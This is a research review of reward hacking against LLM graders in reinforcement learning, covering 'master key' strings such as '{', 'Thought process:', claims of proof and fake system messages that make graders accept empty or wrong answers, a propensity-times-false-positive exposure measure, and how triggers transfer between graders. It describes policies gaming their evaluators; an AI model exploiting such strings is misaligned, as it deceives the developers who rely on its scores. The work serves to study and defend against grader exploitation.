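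The policy learned to praise itself on both of the training sets, one for following instructions and one for medical advice. On the first, this took about 478 steps. The damage showed up in separate tests:

| Training data and test | Before training | Trained without the bonus | Trained with the self-praise bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |
| Medical advice | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |

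In both cases, the policy ended up worse than before training. But on Arena-Hard, where a grader compares pairs of responses, the policy that had learned self-praise from the instruction data scored 10.5, while the one trained without the bonus scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy's new habits happened to suit that grader. If so, the benchmark had a related weakness, and its score hid the damage.

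The experiment shows that a policy will learn a low-content habit if the reward is large enough, though not always. The researchers tested four types of bonus on two training sets, and the policy failed to exploit the bonus in two of the eight combinations. One was a bonus for blessing phrases in the instruction data, probably because the policy hardly ever wrote such phrases there. Because the researchers added the bonuses on purpose, the experiment doesn't show how strongly ordinary graders favour self-praise.

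Graders with no added weakness also reward content that isn't there. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained a policy on medical and science questions, with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular checkpoints, they used three leading models from 2025 and 2026 to recheck the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met. They counted an error only if all three marked the criterion as unmet.

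With the weak grader, the share of new credits that were errors rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The researchers sorted 53,447 errors by type. In 17.9% of them, or about 9,600, the response never made the required statement and the grader inferred it from the context, much as General-Verifier completed unfinished solutions. The policy was therefore earning credit for missing parts of answers that were otherwise far from empty.

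### Noise, a bad specification or hacking?

Some of these errors may be harmless. Every grader makes mistakes, and training can tolerate many of them if they are random. Suppose that a grader accepts each correct response with probability b and each wrong one with probability a, whatever the response looks like. A policy that solves a share c of the problems then earns an average reward of

a + (b − a)c.

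With a = 10% and b = 90%, this is 0.1 + 0.8c. The policy can get more reward only by solving more problems, so the errors slow training without pointing it in the wrong direction.

Another grader might also accept 10% of the policy's wrong responses, but always the ones that begin with a colon. It would look the same as the first grader in an ordinary accuracy test, but in training the policy could earn the full reward from it by starting every response with a colon. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction when they write a grader's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise. A policy can increase the bias by changing what it writes, but not the noise. The experiment by Egashira and colleagues with deliberately faulty checkers is consistent with this distinction.

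Master keys are clearly systematic errors, since one phrase works on many questions and a policy can easily produce it. But a systematic error does no harm if the policy never settles on it. Half of the MATH runs with the ordinary Qwen3-30B grader stayed below 200 false positives, and the untrained DeepSeek grader did well despite its vulnerability to symbols. Whether a policy finds an error depends partly on how often it writes the triggering string before training begins. Some of these runs can therefore fairly be called "tolerable", but the developer may only learn this when the run ends.

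A different objection is that "hacking" blames the policy for the developer's mistake. The developer rewarded the policy for getting a YES from the grader, and it got one. On this view, the developer specified the wrong goal, and the training did what it was supposed to do. The word also suggests intent, and nothing in these experiments shows that the policy had any. In the original collapsed run, the algorithm made certain strings more probable because they earned a reward, which didn't require the policy to know what a grader is. The formal definition from 2022 doesn't involve intent either, since it only compares two policies' scores.

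The objection about intent seems right to me as a warning about the word, but it doesn't make the failure any less real.

The case for calling it plain misspecification is weaker, because the prompt in the master-key experiment told the grader to reject incomplete solutions and the grader failed to reject them.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a case where the rubrics themselves were at fault. Even with the stronger grader, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges that saw no rubric preferred the model from before training. The rubrics mostly rewarded a response for including things, so the trained policy wrote answers that were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A better grader would not have helped, because the grader was applying the rubric largely as written. By contrast, when the response is just a colon or an empty string, rewriting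 the criteria is unlikely to be enough, because they already call for a NO.

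## Predicting which empty answer a model will exploit first

A grader can fail a static test badly and still not be exploited during training. In the runs by Huang and colleagues, the policy exploited a fine-tuned grader but not the DeepSeek model it was made from, although both accepted many empty answers. In November 2026, Lyu and colleagues proposed that this happens because training reinforces a string only if the policy writes it and the grader accepts it, while a static test measures only whether the grader accepts it.

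### Rewards per step

Propensity is how often the policy writes a given string before training against the grader begins. Exposure combines it with the grader's false positive rate:

exposure = propensity × FPR.

Each training step in the runs by Lyu and colleagues had 256 responses. Exposures below are multiplied by 256, so they give the average number of rewards a string would receive per step at the start of training.

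A string that the policy writes 4% of the time and the grader accepts 63% of the time earns about 6.5 rewards per step (256 × 0.04 × 0.63). If the grader accepts a string 90% of the time but the policy writes it only 0.3% of the time, it earns about 0.7. A static test would rank the second string as more dangerous, but no policy in the main runs exploited a string with an exposure below 1.92.

### Planting strings in the policy

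The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The strings came from 14 families in earlier studies, including single symbols, gibberish, reasoning openers and bare claims of correctness. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 of these strings in 174,760 responses that the policy wrote on its own. Even if a grader accepted all 19, they would earn less than 0.03 rewards per step, about 70 times less than any string that a policy exploited first in the later runs.

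The researchers therefore raised the propensities by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with strings from the 14 families. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies, so that every family was used once at each percentage. A grader's FPR for "{" is the same whichever policy it grades, so the rotation changes only how often the policy writes the string.

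Before training, the researchers tested each grader on 471 problems for each string and drew 4,000 responses from the starting policy to measure its propensities. They then trained the policy for 300 steps with the grader as the only source of reward. There were 36 main runs:

- 24 runs combined four graders with hard or easy problems and the three starting policies.
- 9 runs tested three more graders on hard problems.
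- 3 control runs used policies without planted strings.

Every ten steps, the policy answered 100 test problems twice. The researchers counted a family as exploited when the share of wrong but accepted answers from that family had risen by at least five percentage points in two tests in a row.

Researchers planted these strings deliberately, but examples of cheating can also enter training data by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model write training examples for a number puzzle and kept every example that passed an automatic check. About 1.2% of these had passed by cheating, for instance by tampering with the checking program. Without fine-tuning on these examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat in reinforcement learning. After it, several of the others did too, and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached cheating rates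 of 80% to 90%. The proportion was much higher in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues, where the planted strings together replaced about a quarter of the examples.

### Which string came first

The policy exploited a string in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted strings and in none of the three control runs. The researchers then did ten more runs. Before training, they recorded the predicted string and a time window for each run. The table shows how often the top-ranked string on each measure was the one the policy exploited first.

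| Measure | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with two planted strings (6) | Runs with one string blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Highest FPR | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Highest propensity | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the string that came first had neither the highest FPR nor the highest propensity.

FPR alone does better on the easier question of whether a policy will exploit a string at all. On the 24 runs with the first four graders, exposure ranked a string that the policy exploited above one that it didn't 97% of the time, and FPR did so 94% of the time. A small gap is expected, because many strings have an FPR near zero and can't succeed whatever the policy does. Ranking strings by the grader's accuracy on ordinary responses was worse than chance, at 38%.

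The results support using both factors, but they don't establish that multiplying them is exactly right. Lyu and colleagues found that a score giving propensity about half as much weight as FPR, or about one and a half times as much, would still have ranked every main-run winner first. The 12 runs came from only three starting policies, so they are not 12 independent tests. Exploitation rose with the dose, from none of 112 combinations of run and family at 0.3% to two at 1.2% and seven at 4.0%, but the direct test of whether larger doses cause more exploitation narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056).

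Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. A line fitted to the 12 main runs gives the step t for an exposure of x as

t ≈ 281 · x^(−1.03),

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the wait. This is what one would expect if a string had to earn a certain number of rewards before it spread. The strings that came first had earned between 234 and 804 by then, which is a wide range but much narrower than the range of possible exposures.

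The formula suggests that the threshold of 1.92 is partly a product of the 300-step limit. It predicts that a model would start exploiting a string with an exposure of 0.7 at around step 410, after the runs had ended. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) provides stronger evidence against a fixed safe level. The company trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write stories and secretly rewarded it for using the word "Tuesday". At first the word appeared in only 0.16% of stories, or about 0.2 per step at a batch size of 128. After 100 steps it appeared in 47.7%. The speeds are not comparable, because the learning rate was a hundred times higher than in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, and a story can include "Tuesday" and still do the task. But the result shows that a low starting rate can delay exploitation without preventing it.

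### Two strings at a time

Six of the later runs used a much smaller dose, with two planted strings that together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure predicted one string and either FPR or propensity predicted the other. In the table below, each string is followed by its propensity, FPR and exposure, in that order. The "claim of authority" and "claim of proof" both assert that the answer is correct without working anything out.

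| Grader | Exploited first | Other string | Predicted step | Actual step | Other string exploited later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (2.5%, 69%, 4.33) | "Thought process:" (0.7%, 86%, 1.46) | 62 | 40 | step 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{" (2.6%, 69%, 4.55) | "Thought process:" (0.6%, 86%, 1.24) | 59 | 40 | step 170 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority (2.1%, 61%, 3.33) | claim of proof (0.6%, 90%, 1.35) | 82 | 60 | no |
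| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of authority (2.2%, 61%, 3.37) | claim of proof (0.4%, 90%, 0.89) | 81 | 50 | step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of proof (1.4%, 90%, 3.23) | fake system message (1.9%, 30%, 1.43) | 84 | 60 | no |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | claim of proof (1.6%, 90%, 3.66) | fake system message (2.0%, 30%, 1.55) | 74 | 50 | no |

A developer who had tested only the grader would have wrongly expected "Thought process:" in the first two runs and the claim of proof in the next two.

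All six starts fell inside the time windows the researchers had recorded, but they came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. The strings had received about as many rewards as in the main runs, but faster. They may have had less competition because only two strings were planted.

The six runs were also fairly clear cases. The researchers trained a policy only if its measured propensities reliably separated the two predictions, and they dropped one pairing that failed this check. In each run, the winning string had 2.3 to 3.8 times the exposure of the other. It is unknown how well exposure would predict the winner between strings with more similar exposure.

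The last column of the table shows a limit of the method. In three of the first four runs, the other string started to spread later and replaced the winner by step 300, although its starting exposure was well below 1.92. Each time, the grader accepted this later string more often than the winner.

This happens because training compares each response with the average of its group. At the start, the graders in these runs accepted 21% to 22% of responses, so "{" at 69% and "Thought process:" at 86% are well above average, and the more common one gains rewards faster. Once "{" fills most of a group, the average rises towards 69%, so "{" has almost no advantage left, but "Thought process:" still has one. It can take over if the policy still writes it occasionally. In the third run in the table, the policy stopped writing the claim of proof before it could take over, and the claim of authority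 remained the most common.

So exposure predicts the first string, while FPR is a better guide to where a long run ends up.

### Blocking one string

A developer who discovers a master key may add a rule that rejects it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four of the main runs on hard problems with one string blocked. In two runs they blocked the string with the highest FPR, and the policy exploited the same string as in the original run. In the other two they blocked the string that the policy had originally exploited, and the policy switched to a different one. This delayed exploitation by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

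Exposure failed to name the new winner in one of these runs. It pointed to a fake system message, which the policy wrote often but the grader accepted only 30% of the time. The grader accepted 26% of the policy's responses overall, so the message was hardly better than an ordinary attempt, and it never spread. The earlier model of a spreading opener also requires a clear advantage over real attempts. A refined score takes this into account:

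propensity × (FPR − q₀) / √( q₀(1 − q₀) ),

where q₀ is the share of the starting policy's responses that the grader accepts. This score separated exploited from unexploited strings slightly better than exposure did in the main runs (99% against 97%). But it also named the wrong string in the failed run, so the low acceptance rate of the fake message can't be the whole explanation.

### Why exploitation occurred only on hard problems

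Lyu and colleagues built the hard set from problems that the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and the easy set from problems it had solved five to seven times. All exploitation in the main runs occurred on the hard set, even though some strings on the easy set had exposures as high as 9.4.

GRPO, the training algorithm, helps to explain this. Suppose that the grader accepts a share q of the eight responses to a problem, each for a reward of 1. The average reward is q, and the standard deviation is √(8q(1 − q)/7). The algorithm subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so an accepted response gets the weight, or advantage,

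A = (1 − q) / √( 8q(1 − q)/7 ) = √( 7(1 − q) / (8q) ).

Early in training, the vulnerable graders accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems and about 64% on easy ones. At these rates, an accepted "{" gets an advantage of √3.5, or about 1.87, on a hard problem (q = 0.2) and about 0.70 on an easy one (q = 0.64). The advantage is therefore about 2.7 times as large on a hard problem as on an easy one.

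A hard problem and an easy one can produce updates of the same total size. Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that the size depends on √(k(8 − k)), where k is the number of accepted responses out of eight, so it is the same for one accepted response as for seven. If "{" is the only response accepted on a hard problem, it gets the whole upward push, but on an easy problem it may share that push with six correct solutions.

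The easy problems were even safer than the 2.7-fold difference suggests. One grader accepted "{" on 63% of problems. When that grader accepts only 20% of responses on average, writing "{" works much better than a normal attempt, but when it accepts 64%, "{" does no better, and the average advantage of "{" is about zero however often the policy writes it.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises the division by the standard deviation because it gives different questions different weights, which the paper calls a question-level difficulty bias. A variant of GRPO leaves the division out. Lyu and colleagues calculate that this would narrow the gap but not close it. An accepted response would get a weight of 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

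However, easy tasks are not always safe. Prime Intellect found that its model picked up a secretly rewarded word faster when the visible task was either trivial or nearly impossible. The word reached half of the responses after 47 steps when the model had full marks for the task, after 38 when it could hardly score, and after 77 on one of the moderately difficult versions. In that experiment, the word earned a bonus on top of the task score, so a model with full marks could still gain from it. By contrast, an empty answer replaces the solution, so a policy that already solves the problem gains nothing by sending "{" instead.

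The two problem sets in the main experiment also came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not account for the whole contrast.

### Larger policies

The direct evidence for exposure comes from one policy with 1.5 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers and with strings the researchers already knew. It fits the puzzle about the two graders quite well. When both graded the same starting policies, the policy exploited the fine-tuned grader in all three runs on hard problems, and the original grader only in the one run where a string's exposure exceeded 1.92. But nobody measured how often the 7-billion-parameter policy of Huang and colleagues wrote the strings before training, so this explanation of the original runs remains an inference.

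That policy also found "{" and gibberish, though neither was planted. Each training step had 8,192 responses, which gave even rare strings a chance to appear. A string that is absent from a sample of 4,000 responses can still have a propensity of up to about 0.075%, or as many as six occurrences per step. Ruling out rarer strings by plain sampling would soon require as many responses as the training run itself.

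EleutherAI tried a shortcut for estimating how often a model would cheat on programming tasks. It gave a 20-billion-parameter model the beginning of a line of reasoning that made cheating more likely, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to produce that beginning itself. Early in training, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. Their trend did predict which kinds of cheating would become common, but mainly in a comparison between a model trained on cheating and models that weren't, which is much easier than auditing a real training run. The experiment also used fine-tuning on examples instead of reinforcement learning.

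Policy size has no consistent effect in the studies so far. In *Countdown-Code*, the larger models mostly cheated more, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated at all. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their weak-grader medical run using policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and the share of wrongly awarded credits rose about as much as with the original 7-billion-parameter policy.

Other features of a run can matter more than the starting rate of cheating. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 programming runs and found that a policy that cheated more at the start sometimes took much longer to cheat in most of its responses. The timing changed with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of responses per problem, and it varied between repeats of the same setup. This makes a fixed threshold less useful, but it doesn't contradict the results on exposure,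 which compare strings within a single run. The study's simulator may be more practical for large models. After learning from ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, it predicted the median step at which widespread cheating began in a 4-billion-parameter model, with a relative error of about 11%.

Exposure may also miss habits that can accompany a good answer. When Wang and colleagues deliberately rewarded certain features, the policy found them sooner if they tended to occur in successful responses. In the instruction-following runs, specific words were slightly more common in successes than in failures, and the policy began to exploit them at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successes, and the policy took about four times as long to exploit it. A phrase that the policy adds to full solutions might be exploited sooner for the same reason, but a bare colon would not, because it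 never accompanies a correct answer.

A stronger policy might not need to find a string by accident. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that visible cheating appeared in its test environment only once the model also showed a measurable ability to predict what the evaluator would accept. A policy with that ability could start to write strings that it almost never wrote before training, so how often it wrote a string before training would be a poor guide to which one it will exploit first.

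A model's first exploit may be a fluent wrong solution rather than an empty answer. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters without planting any strings, using graders that saw no reference answer. The policies came to exploit the graders with fluent but wrong solutions, which an audit limited to known master keys would have missed. One solution was correct until the last line, where it added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. This result is unsurprising given how often the graders already accepted wrong solutions. Before training, the smaller policy got more than three quarters of its sampled answers wrong, and even the strictest grader accepted about 16% of the wrong ones. Accepted wrong solutions therefore made up about 12% of all responses, compared with less than 2% for the strongest planted string in the two-string runs.

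## How far triggers transfer between questions, graders and model generations

A developer who wants to know how vulnerable graders are to a string has to test each new grader, which takes thousands of verdicts. This would be much less work if the strings that fool one grader also fooled the others. A master key works on many questions by definition. Developers have to test each time whether it also works in another language, with another prompt, on another grader or in another score format, and the results are mixed.

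### Questions, languages and prompts

Li and colleagues give the most detailed figures on transfer between questions. They ran an automated search for strings that turn a grader's NO into a YES, with six open general-purpose models as graders, and then tried each string on many more questions. The median string fooled its grader on 30.3% of them. Arbitrary text would do worse, because these strings had already worked at least once during the search.

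Adding more strings had diminishing returns on MATH, because the most effective ones mostly worked on the same problems. The best single string fooled Llama-3.3-70B on 32.7% of the problems, the ten best together on 61.5%, and the seventy best on 71.0%. All 936 strings together fooled it on 99.85%, so many problems were vulnerable to only a few strings.

Transfer from one test set to another is weaker. On average, 36.8% of the strings that worked on one of the four test sets also worked on at least one other, and only 10.0% worked on all four. Some strings do transfer well. For example, Qwen3-30B accepted a common English word followed by a comma on 65% of the AIME problems, 85% of MATH, 87% of GSM8K and 50% of the Multi-subject questions.

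The best evidence on transfer between languages is still the master-key experiment, which included "Solution" and three rough equivalents in other languages. The table shows how often three of the graders accepted each word, averaged over the five test sets.

| Grader | "Solution" | Chinese 解 | Spanish "Respuesta" | Japanese かいせつ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 81.7% | 84.2% | 76.7% | 67.1% |
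| Qwen2.5-72B | 82.4% | 80.4% | 54.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o | 29.8% | 19.7% | 3.7% | 0.9% |

The Chinese word works about as well as the English one against both open models, while GPT-4o rejects the Spanish and Japanese words almost every time. Language may not be the only reason for these differences, because the words also differ somewhat in meaning. The Japanese word is also written in phonetic script, where a textbook would normally use the characters 解説, and that form may rarely appear at the top of a solution in a grader's training data.

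Changing the prompt can affect a grader's false positive rate as much as changing the string. Qwen2.5-7B accepted "Thought process:" on 24.2% of the MATH problems with the main prompt Zhao and colleagues used, but on 86% of a different set of mathematics problems with the prompt Lyu and colleagues used. A rate measured with one prompt may therefore be a poor estimate for another.

### Phrases from a small model, 2024

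*Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) tested transfer between graders more than a year before the master-key paper. It looked for short phrases that raised the scores given by FlanT5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, then tried the same phrases on three larger models, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-3.5. The phrases had up to four words, mostly words of praise, so they had more content than a colon. They were also appended to a real text instead of replacing it.

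The two tasks had no reference answers. One used 100 news articles with 16 machine-written summaries each, and the other used 60 conversations with six possible replies each. The researchers found the phrases using a fifth of this material and tested them on the rest. In absolute scoring, the grader gave each text a mark from 1 to 5. The table shows the average mark without a phrase and with a four-word phrase.

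| What the grader scored | FlanT5-XL (source) | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall quality | 3.73 → 4.74 | 3.74 → 4.44 | 1.92 → 1.83 | 3.76 → 3.52 |
| Replies, overall quality | 2.93 → 4.63 | 2.32 → 3.09 | 1.57 → 1.61 | 2.57 → 2.36 |

The phrases transferred well to Llama2 and hardly at all to Mistral, and they lowered the scores GPT-3.5 gave. The summaries' ranks followed the same pattern. Each article had 16 summaries, so the average rank was 8.5. Adding the phrase to one summary moved its average rank to 1.03 on FlanT5 and 2.30 on Llama2, but to 9.48 on GPT-3.5 and 10.46 on Mistral, both worse than with no phrase.

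Small changes to the phrase could reverse its effect. A three-word version raised GPT-3.5's marks for replies from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth word lowered them to 2.36. Raina and colleagues suspect that longer phrases fit the peculiarities of FlanT5 too closely. The effect also depended on the scoring criterion. Mistral's scores for overall quality barely changed, but when it scored how well a reply continued the conversation, another four-word phrase raised its average from 2.01 to 3.27.

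The paper's introduction claims more than these results show. It states that all three larger models return the maximum score whatever the text, but Mistral's scores never came close to the maximum of 5. One set of GPT-3.5 scores in the tables is near the maximum, but it is identical to a set of FlanT5 scores, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

Pairwise comparison was much more robust. The grader compared two texts in both orders, and the researchers averaged its probability of preferring the one with the phrase. Without a phrase, this average is 50%. Four-word phrases raised it to only 51.3–57.1% on FlanT5, even though the researchers had searched for phrases that worked in this format. The phrases had at most a mild effect on the larger models.

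Raina and colleagues thought that grading each pair in both orders might explain this, because the phrase has to push the grader towards the first text in one order and towards the second in the other. But when they kept the altered text in one position throughout, the grader was only slightly easier to fool, if at all. Perhaps having a normal text to compare against helps the grader. This protection is limited, since the null model later beat real chatbots in pairwise comparisons.

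### Within and between model families

Li and colleagues could test transfer more directly because they knew which model each of their strings came from. For four graders, they compared strings found on models of the same family with strings found on other families. The table shows any-of-K rates for strings that replaced the whole response, averaged over four test sets of 300 questions each.

| Grader | Built from | Strings from the same family | Strings from other families |
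|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | Llama 3 | 99.1% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | Qwen3 | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| Multi-sub RM | Qwen2.5 | 4.8% | 1.5% |
| Master-RM-7B | Qwen2.5 | 3.8% | 1.0% |

The model family on which the strings were found made a large difference for Omni-Judge but almost none for Qwen3-30B. Omni-Judge accepted far more from the 265 strings found on Llama models than from the 572 found on Qwen and Gemma models, even though a larger set has an advantage in an any-of-K test, where only one string has to succeed.

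The contents of the strings help to explain the contrast. Many of those found on Llama models contain the special markers that separate speakers in a Llama chat, and a grader built from Llama has learned to treat these markers as part of the conversation's structure. Li and colleagues removed every string with a special marker, a speaker's name, a heading such as the one for the reference answer, or a verdict word. The ordinary text that remained from other families rarely fooled Omni-Judge, whose rate fell from 30.4% to 1.4%, but it still fooled Qwen3-30B, whose rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%.

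When the researchers tried strings from the six general-purpose models on four specialised graders, the any-of-K rates ranged from under 4% for General-Verifier on every test set to almost 100% for Omni-Judge on the three mathematics sets. Omni-Judge's rates were by far the highest, but a policy would have to write Llama's chat markers to exploit most of that weakness, and the small policy trained against Omni-Judge never did.

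A search that used Omni-Judge as the source produced no general triggers. Most of the 526 strings it found contained a correct answer to one of the test questions, so the grader was right to accept them for that question. Only 35 were wrongly accepted, each on a single question.

### From verdicts to numerical scores

Strings found on a grader that answers YES or NO can also raise the scores given by a model that outputs a number. Li and colleagues took strings from Llama-3.2-3B and tried them on LMUnit, a 70-billion-parameter scalar evaluator that rates responses from 1 to 5. They used responses that people had rejected in RewardBench, so low scores were appropriate. LMUnit gave a 4 or 5 to 37.7% of the responses without the strings and 80.9% with them. The average score rose from 2.68 to 4.16.

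The increase is less certain than these figures suggest. The 80.9% is an average of the best results at six string lengths, while the 37.7% involves no selection. The paper also describes a test on 100 responses, which should give whole percentages, but the six results include 74.1%, 64.5% and 83.3%. Each of the six equals 20 divided by the number of strings listed for that length (74.1% is 20/27), and the 37.7% baseline equals 20/53. It is therefore unclear what the paper counted.

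Many of the most effective strings also contained chat markers, some together with the word YES. Both models belong to the Llama family. The experiment makes it plausible that a trigger that works with one score format can also work with another, at least within a model family. It doesn't show that a colon or "Thought process:" would do so.

### Strings added to wrong answers

Transfer is much weaker when the string is added to a wrong answer. For their append test, Li and colleagues took the correct answer to a different question, put it in a short concluding sentence, and added one string. Without the string, the graders accepted at most 2% of these wrong answers. The table compares the results with those of the earlier replacement test, using any-of-K rates averaged over four test sets.

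| Grader | String replaces the response | String follows a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | 6.2% | 0% |
| Master-RM-7B | 5.8% | 0% |

Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B failed on almost every question in the replacement test but on only 8% in the append test. Most graders are evidently more likely to reject a response when they can see a wrong answer in it. Part of the drop may also come from the append test using fewer strings, 344 to 531 for most of the general-purpose graders. A question counted as a failure if any of these strings succeeded, so a policy that had settled on a single string would earn less reward than these failure rates suggest.

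The averages again hide large differences between kinds of question. Llama-3.2-3B failed on 62% of the AIME problems and 2% of GSM8K. Omni-Judge did worst on GSM8K, where it failed on 74% of the problems. Every grader except Omni-Judge was tested on only 50 questions per test set, so the individual figures are rough, but Llama's gap of 60 percentage points is too large to be noise.

### Newer models

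The ten master keys also worked on models released after the ones that Zhao and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues used the ten keys as a baseline for their own strings. The table shows how often each grader accepted at least one of the ten.

| Grader | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 37.4% | 55.1% | 93.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B (2024) | 86.1% | 75.2% | 99.2% | 28.2% |
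| Llama-3.3-70B (2024) | 32.7% | 68.0% | 98.7% | 45.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 41.6% | 60.7% | 92.2% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 87.3% | 89.3% | 97.9% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-30B (2025) | 81.8% | 82.9% | 98.3% | 79.2% |

Both Qwen3 models, though newer, did worse than Qwen2.5-7B on all four test sets. Every grader accepted at least one key on more than 90% of the GSM8K questions.

The evidence on models from 2026 comes from Lyu and colleagues' November audit. They tried 14 strings, one from each family, on 471 mathematics problems, let each grader finish its output and counted its last verdict. Qwen2.5-7B and two models from 2026, Qwen3.6-35B and Qwen3.8-27B, had the same prompt and settings, so the prompt can't explain the differences between them.

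Qwen2.5-7B accepted "{" on 69% of the problems, and Qwen3.6-35B accepted it on 84.7%. Qwen3.6-35B's next highest rates were only 3.2%, for "Thought process:", and 0.6%, for a fake system message. Qwen3.8-27B never accepted "{". It accepted "Thought process:" on seven problems (1.5%), "True" on two (0.4%), and no other string.

The best-known reasoning opener had almost stopped working on both 2026 models, while the curly bracket worked better than before on Qwen3.6-35B and not at all on Qwen3.8-27B. Testing Qwen3.6-35B only with reasoning openers would have made it look safe. The models differ in size as well as age, and two models are too few to show a trend. Still, Qwen3.8-27B is good evidence that a general-purpose model can resist all the usual strings, at least with this prompt.

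xVerify-0.5B, a specialised grader about a fiftieth as large, did so too, accepting no string on more than 0.4% of the problems.

These studies did not measure transfer to the proprietary models of 2026. The most recent proprietary models they tested on empty answers are GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, from the 2025 experiment. Li and colleagues left proprietary systems out, and the November audit used only open models. The results for the two new Qwen models suggest that guessing from older versions would be unwise.

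### Two studies, the same strings and opposite results

Comparing graders across studies works only if the studies measure roughly the same thing, and for two specialised graders, General-Verifier and Omni-Judge, they clearly don't. Zhao and colleagues found that these graders accept some of the ten master keys on a large share of questions, while Li and colleagues tried the same ten and found almost no failures.

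The next table compares the highest rate for any single key in the 2025 experiment with the any-of-ten rate from the later study. The any-of-ten rate should be at least as high. Each cell lists the rates for AIME, MATH, GSM8K and Multi-subject, in that order.

| Grader | Output before the verdict | Zhao and colleagues, best single key | Li and colleagues, any of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier | reasoning | 87.0%, 66.8%, 53.4%, 26.7% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0.02% |
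| Omni-Judge | the student's answer | 13.9%, 49.4%, 24.9%, 54.1% | 0%, 0.01%, 0%, 0.34% |
| Multi-sub RM | none | 0%, 0.3%, 0%, 0.5% | 0%, 0.55%, 0%, 0.63% |
| Master-RM-7B | none | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0%, 0.02% |

Prompt wording is an unlikely cause, because both papers print the same templates for General-Verifier and Omni-Judge. The two papers' code could still have filled in the templates differently, for example by adding or omitting the markers that begin a chat.

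The two studies also count questions differently, but this can't explain the gap. Li and colleagues leave out any question on which the grader had already accepted a wrong answer without a master key, while Zhao and colleagues count every question. Li and colleagues never counted fewer than 887 of the 933 AIME problems, so they left out at most 46. In Zhao and colleagues' 2025 experiment, General-Verifier accepted "Thought process:" on about 812 problems. Even if all 46 were among those, it would still have failed on 766 of the remaining 887, or 86%.

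The remaining factor is how each study read the verdict. Li and colleagues define a failure by the grader's scores for YES and NO at the first word of its output. They checked that the verdict comes first, but only on general-purpose models. General-Verifier is supposed to reason before it writes its final decision, and Omni-Judge has to write down the student's answer before it outputs TRUE or FALSE. Comparing the scores before the grader has written any of this misses errors that arise during the writing, such as an invented answer.

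The table fits this explanation well. The two studies' results are close for graders that answer in one word but differ for graders that write something first. The training runs by Li and colleagues fit too, since General-Verifier ruined all five by inventing missing answers in its reasoning.

One piece of evidence counts against it. In a separate check by the same researchers, General-Verifier accepted 99% of correct answers, so their program could at least recognise a YES from this grader. They don't explain how the program read the verdicts, or whether the main test used the same method.

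The November audit by Lyu and colleagues, which let General-Verifier finish its reasoning, provides a partial third measurement. General-Verifier was one of three graders they held back to check their predictions, and they required each of the three to accept at least one string on about 10% of the problems. In one General-Verifier run, the top string had an exposure of 2.74 rewards per step. If the policy wrote that string 4% of the time, the largest planted share, the grader must have accepted it on about 27% of the problems (2.74 / (256 × 0.04) ≈ 0.27). The string may not have been one of the ten keys. But Huang and colleagues found that General-Verifier accepted some symbols and gibberish, so its near-zero rates in the study by Li and colleagues are probably too low.

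The audit didn't include Omni-Judge, so there is no such check for it and the conflict there is still unresolved. It would be easy to settle by running the ten keys once on the 933 AIME problems and recording both the scores at the first word and the verdict at the end.

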